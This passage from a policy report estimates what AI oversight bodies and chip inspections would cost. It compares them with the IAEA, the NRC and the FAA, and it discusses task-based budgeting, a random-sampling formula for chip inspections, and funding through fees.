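Baker's 2023 report shows that winning access for inspections can take much longer than improving equipment. IAEA members could approve new inspection technology by majority vote, but wider inspections needed ratification by individual states. That took years longer, and the new rules still do not apply everywhere.

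States have good reasons to resist inspection. As Daley explains, the access that reassures a rival can also reveal secrets the rival could exploit. Better AI analysis could worsen this problem, because a tool that detects more cheating in a data center's records might also reveal more about how the owner trains its models. States might then offer fewer records to a body that bought such a tool. The body could avoid this by funding methods that prove compliance without revealing anything else, but those are hard to build.

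Some AI bodies lack money, while others lack access to companies. A larger budget would not help the UK institute if a company refused to cooperate. The EU AI Office needs engineers, which more powers would not provide. The US center is short of both money and access.

Granting a legal right of access costs a government little, so a shortage of money doesn't justify not having one. But companies might take the right less seriously if the oversight body had too few staff to use it. Governments can also offer something in return for access, as they did when they gave civilian nuclear technology to states that accepted safeguards. Belfield proposes a similar bargain in which only countries with approved AI oversight could import the most advanced chips. This would work only while the countries offering the bargain controlled the supply, and Horowitz and Kahn expect those countries' lead to be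 temporary.

### Costing the tasks one by one

A government could build a budget from the work it wants done, without reference to the IAEA:

yearly cost = number of cases × cost of each case, added up over all the tasks

The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* shows how this can work. The agency asks for $65.1 million and 280 full-time staff to inspect operating power reactors, or about $686,000 and three people for each of the 95 reactors. It plans to spend $11.9 million on reviewing 11 applications to extend reactor licenses and updating the related guidance, or roughly $1.1 million per application. Members of Congress who want fewer inspections or faster reviews can see from these figures what they would be changing.

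The table applies the method to a single AI oversight body. The $1.5 million per model is the earlier rough estimate for the UK institute, and it is close to the cost of the NRC's license reviews. The staff cost is the IAEA's average. The other figures are assumptions.

| Task | Work per year | Cost of each | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test major new models | 30 models | $1.5 million | 45.0 |
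| Place staff at five leading developers | 50 people | $250,000 | 12.5 |
| Investigate serious incidents | 20 incidents | $1 million | 20.0 |
| Design new tests and do research | 80 people | $250,000 | 20.0 |
| Total | | | 97.5 |

The total is nearly ten times the maximum the US center can receive and somewhat more than the UK institute's planned budget. Paying $500,000 per person to compete with AI companies would raise the total to $130 million, and testing 60 models instead of 30 would raise it to $142.5 million. Countries that shared the results would not each need to pay for every test.

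The estimate does not cover an international inspectorate for AI chips, but Baker's 2023 report compares the work of such inspections with the IAEA's. It uses a formula for random sampling:

chips to examine = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Here F is the number of inspection rounds per year, p is the desired chance of detecting a violation, M is the number of chips a violation would require, and N is the total number of chips. If a violation needed 10,000 of 20 million chips for a whole year, inspectors would have to examine about 4,600 chips for a 90% chance of detecting it. If the violation took only two months, they would need six rounds a year, or about 28,000 examinations.

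Baker assumed a total of 2.5 billion chips and calculated that inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 a year. He estimated that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items in yearly inventories and also checks 25,000 seals. He separately calculated that chip inspections would interrupt work worth 0.006% of the world's economic output, three times the estimated loss from nuclear inspections. He concluded that direct inspection costs would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar, by which he meant less than ten times as large.

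This is the most direct published support for treating the tasks as similar in cost, but Baker calls the calculations extremely rough. They also assume inspectors have a complete list of chips and exclude the cost of developing and making the monitoring technology.

One weakness of costing tasks is that someone must first decide how many models to test and how thoroughly, which nobody has yet done for the US center. Copying a nuclear budget still involves that decision but hides it. If the tasks are listed, a critic who thinks 30 models are too many can challenge that number and see how much money testing fewer would save.

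### National safety regulators

National regulators may be a better comparison than the IAEA and CTBTO because they can order companies within one country to comply. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Sam Altman has suggested AI versions of both the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the IAEA, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Horowitz and Kahn prefer models such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely used technologies.

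The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does that kind of work for American aviation. Its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* lists safety oversight and certification separately from air traffic control, which takes most of the agency's money.

| | NRC | FAA safety oversight and certification | US AI center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, fiscal 2026 | $971.5 million | $1,800.0 million | Up to $10 million |
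| Request, fiscal 2027 | $892.3 million | $1,835.7 million | $27 million |
| Staff, fiscal 2026 | 2,802 full-time equivalents | About 7,200 (estimated) | About 20 (estimated) |
| Main source of money | Fees, $818.9 million | Aviation trust fund | General federal budget |

The FAA staff figure is a rough estimate, made by dividing $1.8 billion by $250,000 per person. The NRC has 97 times as much money as the US center may receive, and the FAA's safety program has 180 times as much.

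Much of that difference reflects what the law requires. The NRC licenses power plants, their operators and many users of radioactive material, and the FAA certifies aircraft and pilots, while the US AI center approves nothing. The NRC's program for operating reactors, which also covers 29 smaller facilities, costs $411.6 million, or about $4.3 million per reactor. This is about nine times as much per reactor as the IAEA has for safeguards. Using a national safety regulator as the benchmark therefore produces a far larger AI budget than using the IAEA, even though both oversee the nuclear industry.

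Politics also affects the regulators' budgets. The NRC's 2027 budget request is 8.1% below its 2026 budget and would cut 196 full-time positions. The agency attributes much of the reduction to efficiencies, but its stated priorities also include deregulation and lower government spending. Its budget, like the IAEA's, is therefore not a neutral measure of adequate oversight.

How the regulators raise money may be more useful to AI policymakers than how much they spend. US law requires the NRC to recover almost all of its budget through fees, excluding certain activities. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) describes a proposal to collect $189.4 million from charges for specific services and $630.3 million from annual fees. The final rule set the annual fee for an operating power reactor at $5.55 million and the hourly rate for NRC staff at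 $337, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. A trust fund financed by aviation taxes covers about 95% of the FAA's expected spending on operations in 2026.

If five leading AI developers split the oversight body's $97.5 million cost equally, each would pay $19.5 million a year. Charging per test would match each developer's bill more closely to the work involved. At the NRC's hourly rate, a test that took 2,000 staff hours would cost the developer $674,000, plus computing. Small developers might need an exemption, since a flat fee that would barely affect Google could ruin a startup.

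Fees could make a regulator reluctant to upset the companies that fund it. The NRC has some protection because Congress sets its budget and a licensee cannot reduce its fee by complaining about an inspection. The NRC can collect fees because nuclear operators need its licenses. AI developers need no license from the US center, so Congress would have to create a legal duty to pay before it could fund the center with fees.
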